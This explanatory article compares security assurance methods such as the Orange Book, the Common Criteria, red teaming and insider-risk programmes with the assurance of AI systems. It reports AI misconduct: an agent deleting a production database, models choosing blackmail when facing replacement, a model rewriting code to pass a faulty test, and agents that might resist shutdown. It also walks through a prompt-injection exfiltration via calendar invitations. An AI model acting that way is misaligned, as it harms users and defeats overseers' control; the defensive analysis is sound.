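# Information security methods in the assurance of AI systems

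## How information security decides whether a system can be trusted

Information security protects information, and the computers that hold it, from people who would read it, alter it or block access to it without permission. Since the late 1960s, its practitioners have also had to work out how a buyer can tell whether to trust a system that somebody else built. Their methods include written descriptions of the expected attacker, staged attacks, checks on people with access, monitoring of activity records, and certificates from independent laboratories. AI companies and government agencies now use many of these methods to judge AI systems, but specialists disagree about how well the methods fit. Much of the disagreement concerns ideas that are decades older than today's AI.

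### Protection and evidence

Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system has the properties claimed for it. Part 1 of the Common Criteria (2022), the international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, defines it as "grounds for confidence" that a product meets its security requirements.

A protection is separate from the evidence that it works, and the same protection can have a lot of evidence behind it or none. A list of features can show that a system has a login screen, but not whether a stranger can get around it. To find out, someone has to read the design, test the screen, try to bypass it, and check that the customer receives the same copy the testers saw.

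The US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985) built this distinction between protection and trust into a standard. A secure system needs four protections: an explicit policy on who may access what, labels on sensitive data, a way to identify users, and a protected log of what they do. Two more requirements concern trust. Independent people must be able to evaluate the mechanisms, and nobody may be able to tamper with them once they are running. The standard also required evidence from throughout a system's life, so a change that might affect the protections called for a new evaluation.

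### Threat models

Calling a system "secure" means little without specifying whom it is secure against. A threat model is a statement of who might attack or misuse a system, what they want, what they can do and what needs protection. In the fixed vocabulary of the Common Criteria, an asset is something the owner values, a threat agent is whoever might harm it, and an adverse action is what the threat agent does to harm it. The vendor also writes down its assumptions about the product's environment, which evaluators take as given.

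For example, an AI email assistant can read its owner's messages and send messages in her name. The assets include the contents of her mailbox and her reputation, since people act on what she appears to write. The threat agent might be a stranger who knows her address and wants her bank statements. He cannot log in to her account, but he can send her any text as often as he likes. The adverse action would be getting the assistant to forward the statements to him. The threat model might include the assumptions that no one else has her phone and that her email provider is honest.

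A tester working from this threat model will write hostile emails and observe what the assistant does with them. The test doesn't cover phone theft, so a good result doesn't show that the owner is protected against it. The threat model changes if the owner is the threat agent and wants the assistant to write a thousand fraudulent invoices. The asset is then other people's money, and a strong password on her account doesn't protect it, because she knows the password.

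### The Orange Book

The first official scheme for grading computer systems came out of a military problem. By the late 1960s, many people could use one large computer at once, from a distance, and some of them were cleared for secrets that others were not. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Department of Defense, set up a task force on the problem in October 1967. In 1972, a study for the US Air Force by James P. Anderson & Co. proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a user or program to reach data against a list of what the rules allow. Anderson required the mechanism to be tamper-proof, to handle every access, and to be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

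The evaluation criteria that grew from this work were nicknamed the "Orange Book" after the colour of the cover. According to a guide from the National Computer Security Center, which ran the evaluations, the original text dates from 15 August 1983, and the Department adopted it as a standard in December 1985 "with a few changes".

The Orange Book sorts systems into classes within four divisions, from D at the bottom to A at the top. Class D is for systems that do not qualify for a higher class. C1 separates users from one another's data and suits people who cooperate and mainly need protection from accidents. C2 makes each user accountable through logins and a record of actions. From B1 upwards, the system attaches sensitivity labels to data and enforces rules that users cannot waive. B2 requires a formal security policy and a search for covert channels, which are hidden ways for one program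 to leak information to another. B3 requires the security-critical part of the system to meet Anderson's conditions, which means removing all code that this part does not need.

A1, the highest class, has the same protections as B3, but the vendor also provides a formal specification of the design and shows that it agrees with a mathematical model of the security policy. Two machines could behave identically for every user and still be in different classes because the examiners had better reasons to trust one of them.

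The Department of Defense also specified how hard its examiners should try to break in. For division C, a team of at least two people had one to three months and had to devise at least five tests of their own to get around the system's protections. Division B required at least fifteen such tests. Division A required at least twenty-five, from a team of at least three people who worked over three to six months and each spent at least fifty hours at the machine.

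The Department did not think that tests were enough. It conceded that no test procedure can be exhaustive for anything as complex as a computer system, so a later attack might always succeed. When designers added security to an existing system, the security-critical part tended to be spread throughout the system, and test results were the only evidence available. The Department therefore put such systems in the lower classes and kept the higher classes for systems whose structure let people reason about them as well as test them.

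### The Common Criteria and the seven levels

An Orange Book class combined protections with evidence, so a vendor could not choose them separately. The book also focused on the disclosure of secrets, which suited a defence ministry better than a payment card maker. European governments and Canada wrote their own criteria. In the 1990s six countries, including the United States, merged these efforts into the Common Criteria, which separate the claims about what a product does from how thoroughly someone has checked them. The details here follow the 2022 edition. A standards retailer lists ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), the ISO edition of Part 1, as superseded, apparently since May 2026.

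A community of users, such as government departments that all need firewalls, can first write a protection profile, which sets out the security needs for that type of product without reference to any one vendor's design. The vendor writes a security target for its own product, describing the threats, the assumptions and the requirements it claims the product meets. The vendor may also claim that the security target conforms to a protection profile. An independent laboratory checks that the claims in the security target are consistent, then examines the product against it. The laboratory sends a pass or fail verdict, with its reasons, to the authority that runs the national scheme.

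The evaluation assurance level (EAL), a grade from 1 to 7, determines how deeply the laboratory examines a system. Part 5 of the Common Criteria (2022) specifies the requirements for each level. The standard rates attackers by "attack potential", a measure of the effort an attack takes, given the attacker's expertise, resources and motivation, and the opportunity the weakness offers.

| Level | Official name | What the examination adds | Attacker considered |
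|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | Independent tests against the specification, and a search for published weaknesses | One who uses publicly known weaknesses |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | The developer's design information and test results, and an analysis of vulnerabilities | Basic |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | Fuller test coverage, and controls on the place where the product is developed | Basic |
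| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | More of the design, and the source code or hardware drawings behind the security functions | Enhanced-basic |
| EAL5 | Semi-formally designed and tested | Design descriptions in a semi-formal style, and a more orderly structure | Moderate |
| EAL6 | Semi-formally verified design and tested | A formal model of selected security policies, and a layered, simple design | High |
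| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | Formal proof that the design descriptions correspond, and a repeat of all the developer's tests | High |

Evaluation costs more at higher assurance levels. A laboratory can complete an EAL1 evaluation without the developer's help. EAL4 is the highest level that a vendor can probably afford for an existing product, and EAL7 is practical only for products with a narrow security function that mathematicians can analyse in full.

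An EAL records how closely the laboratory examined the product against the vendor's own security target, not how secure the product is. A device at EAL6 might have a target that claims only that it keeps an accurate log, while a device at EAL2 might have one that claims it encrypts every file. A buyer who wants to keep files secret needs the second device, although the laboratory examined it much less closely. The Common Criteria warn that an evaluation is meaningful only in light of the properties and methods it covered, and that a poor choice of either can make the result meaningless. The record of how well certified products have held up in practice is contested.

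### Attacks, insiders and alarms

Besides examining products in a laboratory, the field uses penetration testing, in which people look for weaknesses by trying to break into a system with the owner's permission, usually within an agreed scope and time. The Orange Book's examiners had to know the "flaw hypothesis" method, in which testers study a system, list the places where it might fail, and then test them. A penetration test can reveal a real way into the system and provide enough detail for the developer to close it.

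Red teaming means testing a system, with its owner's permission, by simulating an adversary's attack. The name comes from military exercises in which a red team plays the enemy. Security professionals often reserve the term for an exercise broader than a penetration test. The team adopts an adversary's goal, such as reaching the payroll records, and tries whatever route works, including tricking a clerk over the phone. The defenders may not know about the exercise in advance. AI developers use the term more loosely, for almost any organised attempt to make a model misbehave.

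Both of those methods usually start with an outside attacker. Insider risk is the risk of harm, intended or not, from someone or something with legitimate access. The traditional answer is to vet people and then limit what even vetted people can reach. The Department of Defense, for example, required both a clearance and a need to know for access to classified material. It also restricted software. From class B1 upwards, a program may read a file only if the program's level is at least as high as the file's, and may write to a file only if the program's level is no higher than the file's. This rule works without anyone having to know whether the program can be trusted. A program running at the secret level can read secret files but cannot copy them into an unclassified one, even if its author hid an instruction to do so.

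Intrusion detection means watching records of activity for signs of attack or misuse, so it depends on good records. A C2 system had to log the time of each security-relevant event, the user, the type of event, and whether it succeeded. A B3 system also had to raise an alarm when suspicious events passed a threshold and, if they continued, stop them with as little disruption as possible. The threshold is hard to set because harmless events vastly outnumber harmful ones, and false alarms can hide real ones.

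Accreditation is an official's decision to accept the remaining risk of running a particular system in a particular place. The Department of Defense did not treat a product's rating as accreditation. The official had to weigh the rating together with the actual users, the sensitivity of the data, physical security and office procedures, and he remained responsible for the result. The Common Criteria likewise treat an evaluation as one input to accreditation and leave the decision outside the standard. The same email program might be acceptable in a bakery but not in a foreign ministry. Department rules also required contractors who handled classified data to get a new approval after major changes, including changes to software that affected security.

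### What is unusual about an AI system

These methods were developed for software that people wrote line by line. Programmers write the software that trains and runs a language model, but not the model's behaviour. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model's output fits the examples and ratings that its developers supply. No passage in those numbers corresponds to the rule "do not forward the owner's mail to strangers". An examiner at EAL4 can read the source code of a security function and see how it enforces a rule. A model's learned tendency to refuse has no such source code, and no design document that the numbers are supposed to match. An examiner can still read and test the ordinary software around the model, such as a short piece of code that holds every outgoing message until the owner presses "approve".

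Outputs also vary between runs. A language model calculates how likely each possible next piece of text is, and the software that runs it usually picks among the likely ones partly at random. The same request can therefore be refused in one run and fulfilled in another. A single passed test is weak evidence, so testers have to estimate how often a system fails. If an assistant has a one-in-a-thousand chance of misbehaving in each run, independently of the others, the chance that a hundred test runs all come out clean is 0.999 to the power of 100, or about 90 per cent.

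Trust also depends on what the system can do. An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools so that it can carry out multi-step tasks by itself. The email assistant is an agent with modest abilities, while others write and run code, buy things or change records. An agent acts with real permissions, often borrowed from the person it works for, so its mistakes have real effects, such as sent messages and deleted files. Unless the designers gave the agent its own identity, the activity log will show only that the owner's account sent the message.

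Some of the terms for what can go wrong are new. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse. The attacker is the user, such as the owner who wants fraudulent invoices and might tell the assistant that they are props for a film. In prompt injection, an AI system follows hostile instructions hidden in material it reads, and the user is the victim. For example, the stranger from the threat model might write in a newsletter that the assistant should forward the latest bank statement to his address. Both the owner's request and the stranger's sentence reach the model as text, and the model may act on the wrong one.

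Misalignment is a model's pursuit of goals or behaviour that its developer or operator did not intend. It includes clumsy shortcuts, such as when an owner asks for an empty inbox and the assistant deletes forty unread messages, one of them from her landlord. It also includes the possibility that worries some researchers most, a model that works against its operators and conceals it. Neither case requires a hostile email or a dishonest user, so whoever writes the threat model must either list the assistant itself as the threat agent or leave that entry blank.

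## The case for assuring AI systems with existing security methods

Some security specialists accept that AI systems are unusual but still want to assure them with existing methods. The fullest statement of this view, *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025), comes mostly from Carnegie Mellon University and its Software Engineering Institute. It describes AI red teaming as a "domain-specific evolution" of the red teaming that security professionals have practised for decades. The US Department of Defense funded the work through its contract for running the institute, but the paper doesn't represent the government's views.

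### A model inside ordinary software

Customers rarely use a model on its own. A chatbot, a self-driving car or the email assistant consists of one or more models inside many layers of ordinary software, which store passwords, fetch messages and carry out the model's requests. An attacker who wants the owner's bank statements will get in through whichever layer is easiest. If the code that fetches the mail has a known vulnerability, he has no reason to spend a week writing prompts to trick the model. A red team that tests only the model, or only the software, therefore doesn't imitate a realistic attacker.

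Two components that are each safe alone can be unsafe together because of how they interact. Designers can also build a secure system from insecure components by putting the right controls around them, which matters a great deal for AI because many weaknesses of models have no known fix.

Security also has established methods, professional norms, tools, and organisations that connect the people who find flaws with the people who can fix them. Sinha and colleagues expect that extending these to AI will be quicker and cheaper than building a second set from scratch. Red teams have already adapted to the internet, cloud services and networked household devices. Similarly, *AI Red Teaming*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), treats AI red teaming as one part of the testing and evaluation that software developers have used for more than four decades, and urges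 AI evaluators to build on that work rather than start again.

Opponents think that AI is fundamentally different from software and needs its own reporting centres and reward schemes for people who find flaws. Sinha and colleagues reply that the distinction matters little to a defender, because an attacker will take the easiest path through both. The earlier adaptations are encouraging, but they concerned handwritten software. The paper also reports no trial in which a combined team found more flaws than two separate teams.

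### Two literatures that rarely meet

The evidence for a divide comes from a literature review that largely the same group of researchers produced for the institute in 2025. It covers 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cyber red teaming, and Sinha and colleagues use it to compare which stages of an engagement each literature mentions. Four stages appear in none of the AI papers:

- pre-engagement, when the testers and the system's owner agree on what to test and how
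- scanning, when the testers find out which parts of the system they can reach
- vulnerability analysis, when they work out which of those parts may be weak
- exploitation of flaws in ordinary software.

The cyber papers cover the stages better, but not one of them describes a team exploiting an AI component. Every AI paper does.

Part of this contrast probably comes from how people classify papers. A paper counts as AI red teaming largely because it attacks a model, so it is unsurprising that all 99 do. The missing stages are more informative, because a team that attacks a model can still agree on a scope first. However, the comparison covers only what researchers chose to publish. An academic paper on jailbreaks usually presents a technique, and a company's red team may do careful scoping without publishing it.

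Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has also complained more than once that the term "red teaming" is used loosely. CSET's *What Does AI Red Teaming Actually Mean* cites experts who think attacking a model with prompts is more like stress testing, which pushes software to its limits, than like traditional cyber red teaming. CSET's *How to Improve AI Red Teaming* calls cyber red teaming relatively mature and the definition of AI red teaming "fuzzier".

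Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, object that most AI testing covers only the model. They would keep those tests and add tests of the whole system across seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At inception, the red team would ask whether the job needs AI at all, and at retirement, what remains in the backups. For the email assistant, that would mean finding out what happens to copies of the owner's messages when the company shuts the service down.

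However, they don't want to copy security practice in full. Sinha and colleagues define red teaming by its imitation of an adversary. Majumdar and colleagues think that cybersecurity narrowed red teaming, an older military practice that also questioned a plan's assumptions, and they want managers and lawyers to take part as well as engineers. They also concede that security methods may not transfer well to systems whose behaviour is probabilistic and depends on the people around them.

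### What AI testers would borrow

The previous section's threat model for the email assistant was imagined. Cyber red teams try to base theirs on known adversaries. They describe a particular group or type of attacker, including its goals, resources and usual methods, and update the description using the system's own records and reports of attacks on other organisations. They then spend their limited time on the weaknesses that such an attacker would most likely exploit and whose exploitation would do the most damage.

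Sinha and colleagues think that much jailbreak research reports a slightly higher success rate without asking whether an attacker could get the same material more easily. A jailbreak that makes a chatbot explain how to pick a lock matters little if a web search turns up the same instructions. A threat model based on past attackers can miss a new kind of attack, and Sinha and colleagues allow speculative threat models if testers state them openly and keep them realistic.

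Rules of engagement are the written terms that the testers and the host, the organisation whose system they attack, agree on before the test. They set the scope, the threat model, the limits on what testers may do and the legal position. They also specify who reports flaws to whom and when the testers may publish. The terms affect the result because testers who are barred from part of a system, such as the login page, cannot find the flaws in it.

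The host should protect good-faith testers from legal action, and the testers should stay within the agreed limits and follow the host's priorities. The testers have to demonstrate a flaw and describe its risk fairly, and the host has to work with them on a remedy. Sinha and colleagues find that the usage policies of leading AI companies often don't protect good-faith researchers, and that researchers often skip the normal steps for reporting a flaw.

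Finally, AI testers could borrow the security field's practice of sharing tools. Kali Linux and Metasploit each bring together many programs for testing security, so a team can run routine checks quickly and combine tools. Most AI red-teaming tools are research code without regular maintenance, and they usually don't test the software around the model. Sinha and colleagues want AI testers to publish tools that work with the existing collections and keep a record of each test so others can repeat it. They believe defenders gain more from public tools than criminals do.

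### An engagement on the email assistant

Suppose the company that sells the email assistant hires a red team of four people, two of whom have attacked language models before. They start by setting the rules of engagement. The team may attack the assistant, the code that fetches and sends mail, and the company's website. It may not touch the mail provider's servers, because the provider hasn't given permission. It must use ten test mailboxes full of invented bank statements, and it may not phone the company's staff. If a hostile message reaches a real customer, the team has to stop and call a named engineer. The company promises not to sue over anything the team does within these limits, and the team may publish its findings ninety days after the final report.

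The threat agent is again a stranger who wants bank statements, but the company can now describe him better. Its records show that most attempts on its customers come from fraudsters who send one message to thousands of addresses. Such a fraudster has an email account and a few evenings to spend on the attack, but no access to the model's internals, so the team leaves out attacks that require it. The rules also exclude the dishonest owner who wants fake invoices.

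Next, the team maps the system and finds that the assistant can send information out in three ways: by writing emails, creating calendar invitations, and loading pictures from websites when it prepares a summary. The testers list the flaws they suspect and start with the easiest. A fraudster would first try a published weakness in an old version of the login software, but the company has installed the update.

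The testers then send newsletters with a hidden instruction to forward the latest bank statement. In some runs the assistant follows the instruction and drafts the email. The email is not sent, because the company's code holds every outgoing message until the owner presses "approve".

A tester with a background in ordinary software notices that the code doesn't hold calendar invitations. The programmers had never thought of an invitation as a message, although it has a description field and can go to any address. The team rewrites the newsletter to include a request for a meeting with the stranger, with the statement in the invitation's description, and the bank details arrive in the stranger's calendar.

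The attack requires both the model's weakness and the gap in the code. A team that tested only the model would have reported that it sometimes follows instructions in newsletters, and the company could have pointed to the "approve" button as a safeguard. Testing only the software would have shown that invitations worked as the programmers intended.

The final report describes the steps in enough detail for the company's engineers to repeat the attack. It also covers how often each newsletter worked, who could plausibly send one and what a customer could lose. The team recommends that the code hold invitations as well as emails. It also recommends blocking pictures from unknown websites, a possible leak that it ran out of time to test. The engineers make both changes, and the team tries the attack again to check that it fails. The report ends by stating that the model still follows some hidden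 instructions and that nobody has tested phone calls or dishonest owners.

### How NIST extends its security controls to AI

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is also building on existing security methods. Its publication SP 800-53 catalogues security controls, which are safeguards that an organisation can put in place and an assessor can check, such as event logging. A baseline is a standard selection of controls for systems of a given importance. A control overlay adapts a baseline to a particular technology or setting.

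NIST (2026) showed how this would work in an outline for predictive AI, such as systems that forecast when a machine will need repair or screen job applicants. NIST matches its own list of attacks on AI with controls in the catalogue, notes which controls the organisation should already have from the baseline for systems of moderate importance, and tailors the controls to the use.

The change can be small. The baseline already includes least privilege, the rule that everyone gets only the access their work requires. The outline keeps the rule's wording and adds an explanation that it covers models and data pipelines as well as people. If NIST applied the same reading to the email assistant, an assessor could ask why a program that only summarises mail has permission to delete it.

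The provisional list also includes penetration testing, input checks and output filtering. Formal correspondence, another method on the list, is harder to apply to AI systems. It requires the sort of proof that the Orange Book demanded for class A1, which engineers might manage for a small piece of code around a model but not for the model's learned behaviour.

The work is also behind schedule. NIST first aimed to publish a draft overlay early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025, and the January outline moved the target to April to June 2026. NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, updated on 20 October 2026, lists no draft after that outline. The new title follows a September 2026 executive order that requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence". The volume on AI agents, which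 would cover the email assistant, is the last of five planned, and NIST expects to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

A second NIST project is more general. In *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) went through the outcomes that NIST's Cybersecurity Framework sets for a security programme and noted what AI changes about each. They considered organisations that secure their own AI systems, use AI for defence or face attackers who use it. Where they found nothing specific to AI, they wrote "standard cybersecurity practices apply".

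That phrase drew objections. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) reports more than 1,400 comments on the draft and strong support for building on existing practice. For example, it says that encrypting a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, in storage is no different from encrypting other stored data. Some commenters replied that language models bring prompt attacks, theft of weights and training-data risks that go beyond what standard controls cover. Both points can be true, because encryption protects the file on the disk but doesn't stop a customer from sending the running model thousands of questions and training a copy on the answers.

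NIST now prefers to say that it identified no AI-specific considerations for the security programme, which sounds more modest, but the definition it favours still describes the existing programme as sufficient. NIST planned a fuller public draft for 2026, but in November the project page, renamed *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments". A company choosing an email assistant in 2026 could therefore use NIST's general catalogue, but had no finished NIST overlay for agents.

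### What the authors concede

Cyber red teams would need to add to their current skills to test AI, according to Sinha and colleagues. Models succeed and fail in ways that people don't predict, and some failures appear only in rare situations. Testers know where to look for common software flaws, which usually come from one isolated mistake, such as forgetting to check an input, but they have no list of the situations in which a model might fail. The researchers suggest randomised tests, varied conditions and new methods for finding rare failures, which security teams would have to develop with AI specialists.

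Models are also opaque. The tester who found the gap in the calendar code could point to the lines that caused it. Her colleague could show that the assistant obeyed the newsletter, but could not explain why it obeyed one wording and ignored another. Sinha and colleagues note that some ordinary software is also a black box to testers because its maker keeps the source code private, but the maker can still read that code.

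Some harms fall outside security's usual scope. Cyber red teams mostly look for harm to an organisation, such as lost money or a damaged reputation, but a chatbot can also worsen a user's mental health without a security breach. Sinha and colleagues would bring in psychologists or sociologists for such cases, and chemists or virologists where a model might help someone make a weapon. They also want support for testers who have to read disturbing material. These tests would follow security procedures, with experts from other fields making most of the judgements about harm.

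The largest departure is misalignment, where the software itself becomes the adversary. In 2025 Sinha and colleagues thought that misaligned systems posed very little risk so far or misbehaved only in artificial scenarios, though they expected the concern to grow and compared it to insider threats. In October 2026, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for incidents that arise while developers train or evaluate AI agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the practices build on NIST's existing guidance for security incidents, but the agencies had to add a new category, which they call an "SI control incident". The AI system is the source of such an incident, rather than the target as in an ordinary security incident, because an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach its operator's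 limits.

The agencies treat prompt injection as a form of instruction, even though it comes from an attacker. So if the email assistant leaks a bank statement because of instructions in a stranger's newsletter, the leak alone is not a control incident, though bypassing the "approve" button without any such instructions could be.

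## The case for treating an AI model as a possible insider

Employers include instructed actions in insider risk, whereas the US agencies limit control incidents to actions that nobody instructed. A clerk who posts a bank statement to a fraudster has harmed the customer, whether he took a bribe, believed a forged letter or misread an address. Some specialists therefore want organisations to assess a model that has credentials as they would an employee who has access.

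### Harm without malice

A US national policy of November 2012 defines insider threat as the threat that an insider will use authorised access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm the country's security. This harm includes espionage, terrorism and the loss of a department's resources. The policy appears in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents*. NIST's glossary has a version that covers harm to other organisations and to individuals, and the U.S. Department of Commerce uses almost the same words to define "insider risk".

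An investigator who applies this definition doesn't have to prove malice, which makes it useful for AI systems, because specialists disagree about whether a model can intend anything. If an agent uses a valid password to erase a payroll database, the department loses the database whether or not the agent intended harm.

The UK's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) used to define an insider as someone who exploited, or intended to exploit, their access for unauthorised purposes. Since 2023 it has applied the word to anyone who has, or used to have, authorised access to an organisation's resources or knowledge of them. Paul Martin, who used to run the NPSA's predecessor, and Sarah Mercer, who studies AI agents at the Alan Turing Institute, report this change in *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025). They prefer a narrower definition, a person who "betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful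 ways", and would replace "person" with "entity" to include AI. Under the NPSA's broad definition, calling a model an insider means that it has access and that someone ought to assess it, not that it has done anything wrong.

### A coding agent as an insider

Martin and Mercer start from four dimensions that people use to judge one another's trustworthiness: benign intentions (meaning well towards you), integrity (keeping to acceptable ethical standards), competence (being able to do the job) and consistency (reliably doing what one has said one will do). They think the last three apply reasonably well to AI. Benign intentions are harder to apply, because a model's outputs depend on its training and instructions. Martin and Mercer also warn that a good record can be dangerous, because people check a system less when it is nearly always right and can then miss a serious falsehood.

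They use past cases to identify six variables on which human insiders differ: intentionality, external influence, covertness, timing, access and competence. They add vulnerability, physicality and accountability. Suppose a company selling payroll software deploys a coding agent built on another firm's model. The agent uses an engineer's credentials to read customers' error reports, change the code and run it.

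| Variable | What it covers | The coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Intentionality | Whether the insider does harm deliberately | It deletes a table of salaries to clear an error, and the cause could be its training, its instructions or neither |
| External influence | Whether an outsider directs the insider | Anyone who can file an error report can put instructions in front of it |
| Covertness | How hard the harmful acts are to detect | It makes more changes in a day than the engineers can read, and its summary may omit the deletion |
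| Timing | When the tendency to do harm appears | Before purchase, through training data, or later, through an update or edited instructions |
| Access | What the insider can legitimately reach | The engineer's credentials open the salary database, which most repairs don't require |
| Competence | The skill available for doing harm | It writes and runs code quickly in every part of the product |
| Vulnerability | The weaknesses that others can exploit | Prompt injection, and sometimes flattery |
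| Physicality | The ability to act on physical objects | None directly, though its code could stop thousands of payments |
| Accountability | Who answers for the harm | The engineer, the company and the model's developer could each blame another |

The company can fill in most of the table without deciding whether the agent has intentions. It can also improve one row immediately by giving the agent credentials that don't open the salary database. People tend to collect access as they change roles, because nobody cancels their old permissions, and some insiders deliberately acquire more. Martin and Mercer suggest that an agent could also acquire more access by telling an administrator that it needs another password to finish its work.

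Broad access can be enough for an AI agent to cause serious damage. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* describes an agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car businesses. In May 2026, the agent encountered mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted an entire production database and its backups. According to the chief executive, it had blanket permission to run deletion commands without asking anyone. The article mentions no outside attacker or concealment.

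Martin and Mercer may have been too quick to dismiss the risk that an AI model, like some employees, will turn against the company shortly before it leaves. They saw no obvious equivalent in AI because current models are not self-aware. However, *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) cites simulations in which models facing replacement sometimes chose blackmail or leaked information. A model may not need self-awareness to behave this way, so the company should keep monitoring the agent in its last weeks of service.

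### Vetting and supervision

Martin and Mercer divide protective measures into three groups. Pre-trust measures come before access. For a job applicant, they include an interview and checks on identity, qualifications and criminal record. For a model, they include tests before deployment and a look at the training data and the model card, in which the developer describes the model's purpose and test results. Martin and Mercer imagine that a body such as the UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, could keep records for models equivalent to criminal records.

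In-trust measures apply once the insider has access, and include access limits, checks on data leaving the organisation, monitoring, investigation and sanctions, such as decommissioning a model. Foundations support the measures taken both before and after access is granted. They include governance, risk management and a culture in which staff take security seriously. Martin and Mercer list the same foundations for human and AI insiders, since these measures concern the organisation rather than the insider. The human and AI lists differ most in the measures taken before access is granted, so existing practice helps least when a company is deciding whether to give a model access.

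Personnel security also has a long history, but Martin and Mercer say that many of its practices have only a limited basis in empirical evidence, and they call the evidence on both human and AI insiders "flimsy". Their earlier commentary, RUSI's *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, made a similar admission. Practitioners still struggle to find reliable signs that a particular employee is becoming a risk. Narcissism and a few other personality traits are associated with a slightly higher risk, but that isn't enough for an employer to decide whom to reject.

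Psychological tests look even weaker for models. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave seven models a questionnaire with 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger one later. The answers show how steeply someone discounts the future, and a person's score is stable enough over a year for psychologists to treat it as a trait. Adding a sentence about being under pressure raised the models' discount rate 2.8-fold in a new conversation and 12.6-fold after a first round of answers. They conclude that the models were responding to cues in the conversation, so a vetting officer could get very different scores by changing the order of the questions.

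Asking a model what it would do, the equivalent of a security interview, did no better. Ozer and Nti presented 200 written dilemmas to OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which never chose the dishonest shortcut. They then gave it small programming tasks, each with a specification and five tests. One test contradicted the specification, so no correct solution could pass all five. GPT-5.6 rewrote its code to satisfy the faulty test in 103 of 120 attempts. The instructions partly explain this result, because they told the model to follow the specification but also said that a task would be accepted when every test passed. Even so, the model's answers to the dilemmas poorly predicted what it did when a shortcut was available.

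The comparison with employees can still reveal what a safety plan has missed. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) checked a research exercise about a company called RobotCorp against the NPSA's guidance on human insiders. Both treated sabotage as a central concern, but the RobotCorp analysis had not considered that an AI system might influence employees, give a malicious one new skills, or open the company's data to an outsider. A checklist can be useful in this way even if nobody has shown that it predicts which insiders will do harm.

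### Models on classified networks

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) applies the official definition to the US government's own models. The June memorandum comes from Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. It reduces insider risk to two elements: authorised access, and actions that can damage national security, whether intended or not.

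AI models have documented access to sensitive government systems. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, has models on classified networks. Its GenAI.mil service has reached more than 1.3 million users, and agents that personnel create there may work with the department's most sensitive unclassified data.

Pistillo and colleagues match harmful behaviour from research settings with offences that security officers already know. If a model secretly passed classified files to a journalist, that would be a leak. Tampering with a task could count as sabotage, and copying its own weights to an outside computer as theft. Exposing a file by mistake would be a "spill", the official term for an accidental disclosure.

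The memorandum calls the resulting risk "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk that people pose. It also concedes that misbehaviour in artificial tests does not mean deployed models will misbehave. The matching shows only that a model could do the same kinds of damage as a person, not that the damage is equally likely or that the same precautions would prevent it.

Most of the government's insider rules refer to "a person" or "personnel". The 2012 policy defines an employee broadly, as any category of person who acts on a department's behalf, but an AI agent that does so isn't a person. Pistillo and colleagues call this a coverage gap and suggest it could make models a greater risk than employees, for whom programmes already exist.

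The gap is probably only partial, because the same policy requires agencies to monitor user activity on classified networks, and an AI agent's activity passes over those networks too. But the policy also tells agencies to compare suspicious activity with the user's foreign travel, finances and disciplinary record. A model has none of these, and if it works through an analyst's account, investigators may check the analyst's records instead.

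The material on AI that CISA added to its insider threat guide in September 2026 covers the use of AI to manipulate or deceive, but doesn't assess AI's role in insider incidents more broadly, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide With New Mitigation Advice*. Kovalsky, who works for a security vendor, reports in *The First Federal Guidance on AI Agents Is Here* that in May 2026 CISA, the National Security Agency and their foreign partners told organisations to establish exactly what an agent can reach before granting it access. Many organisations would find this difficult. FedScoop's *Why federal agencies need to rethink trusted access* cites a survey from a US defence agency in which 44 per cent of organisations had little or no view of what their agents were doing.

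Pistillo and colleagues propose adapting the government's vetting of cleared staff to AI models. Agencies would test each model adversarially in the setting where it will work, to find out whether it can misuse its access and how readily it does so. They would monitor it continuously, and report and block misaligned actions promptly. They would add controls to prevent harm from a model that gets past both the tests and the monitoring. Officials would use a written list of disqualifying behaviour to decide when to withdraw a model's access and begin a formal review. Approval would last only as long as the evidence supported it, much as the government now vets cleared staff continuously.

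Some officials already apply part of this reasoning. At an event in October 2026, an Agriculture Department security lead said he would not give an AI agent his own privileges (MeriTalk, *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight*, 2026). He doubted that agencies had enough staff to keep a person involved at every step, but a customs official at the same event said a human must always be involved.

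### Nothing to lose

An employee who sells secrets risks losing his salary, his reputation and possibly his freedom. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that AI agents do not by default value money or liberty, so it is unclear how fines or prison could deter them. Designers could try to give agents these interests, but an agent that valued its own funds might put them before its user's funds, and one that valued its freedom might resist shutdown.

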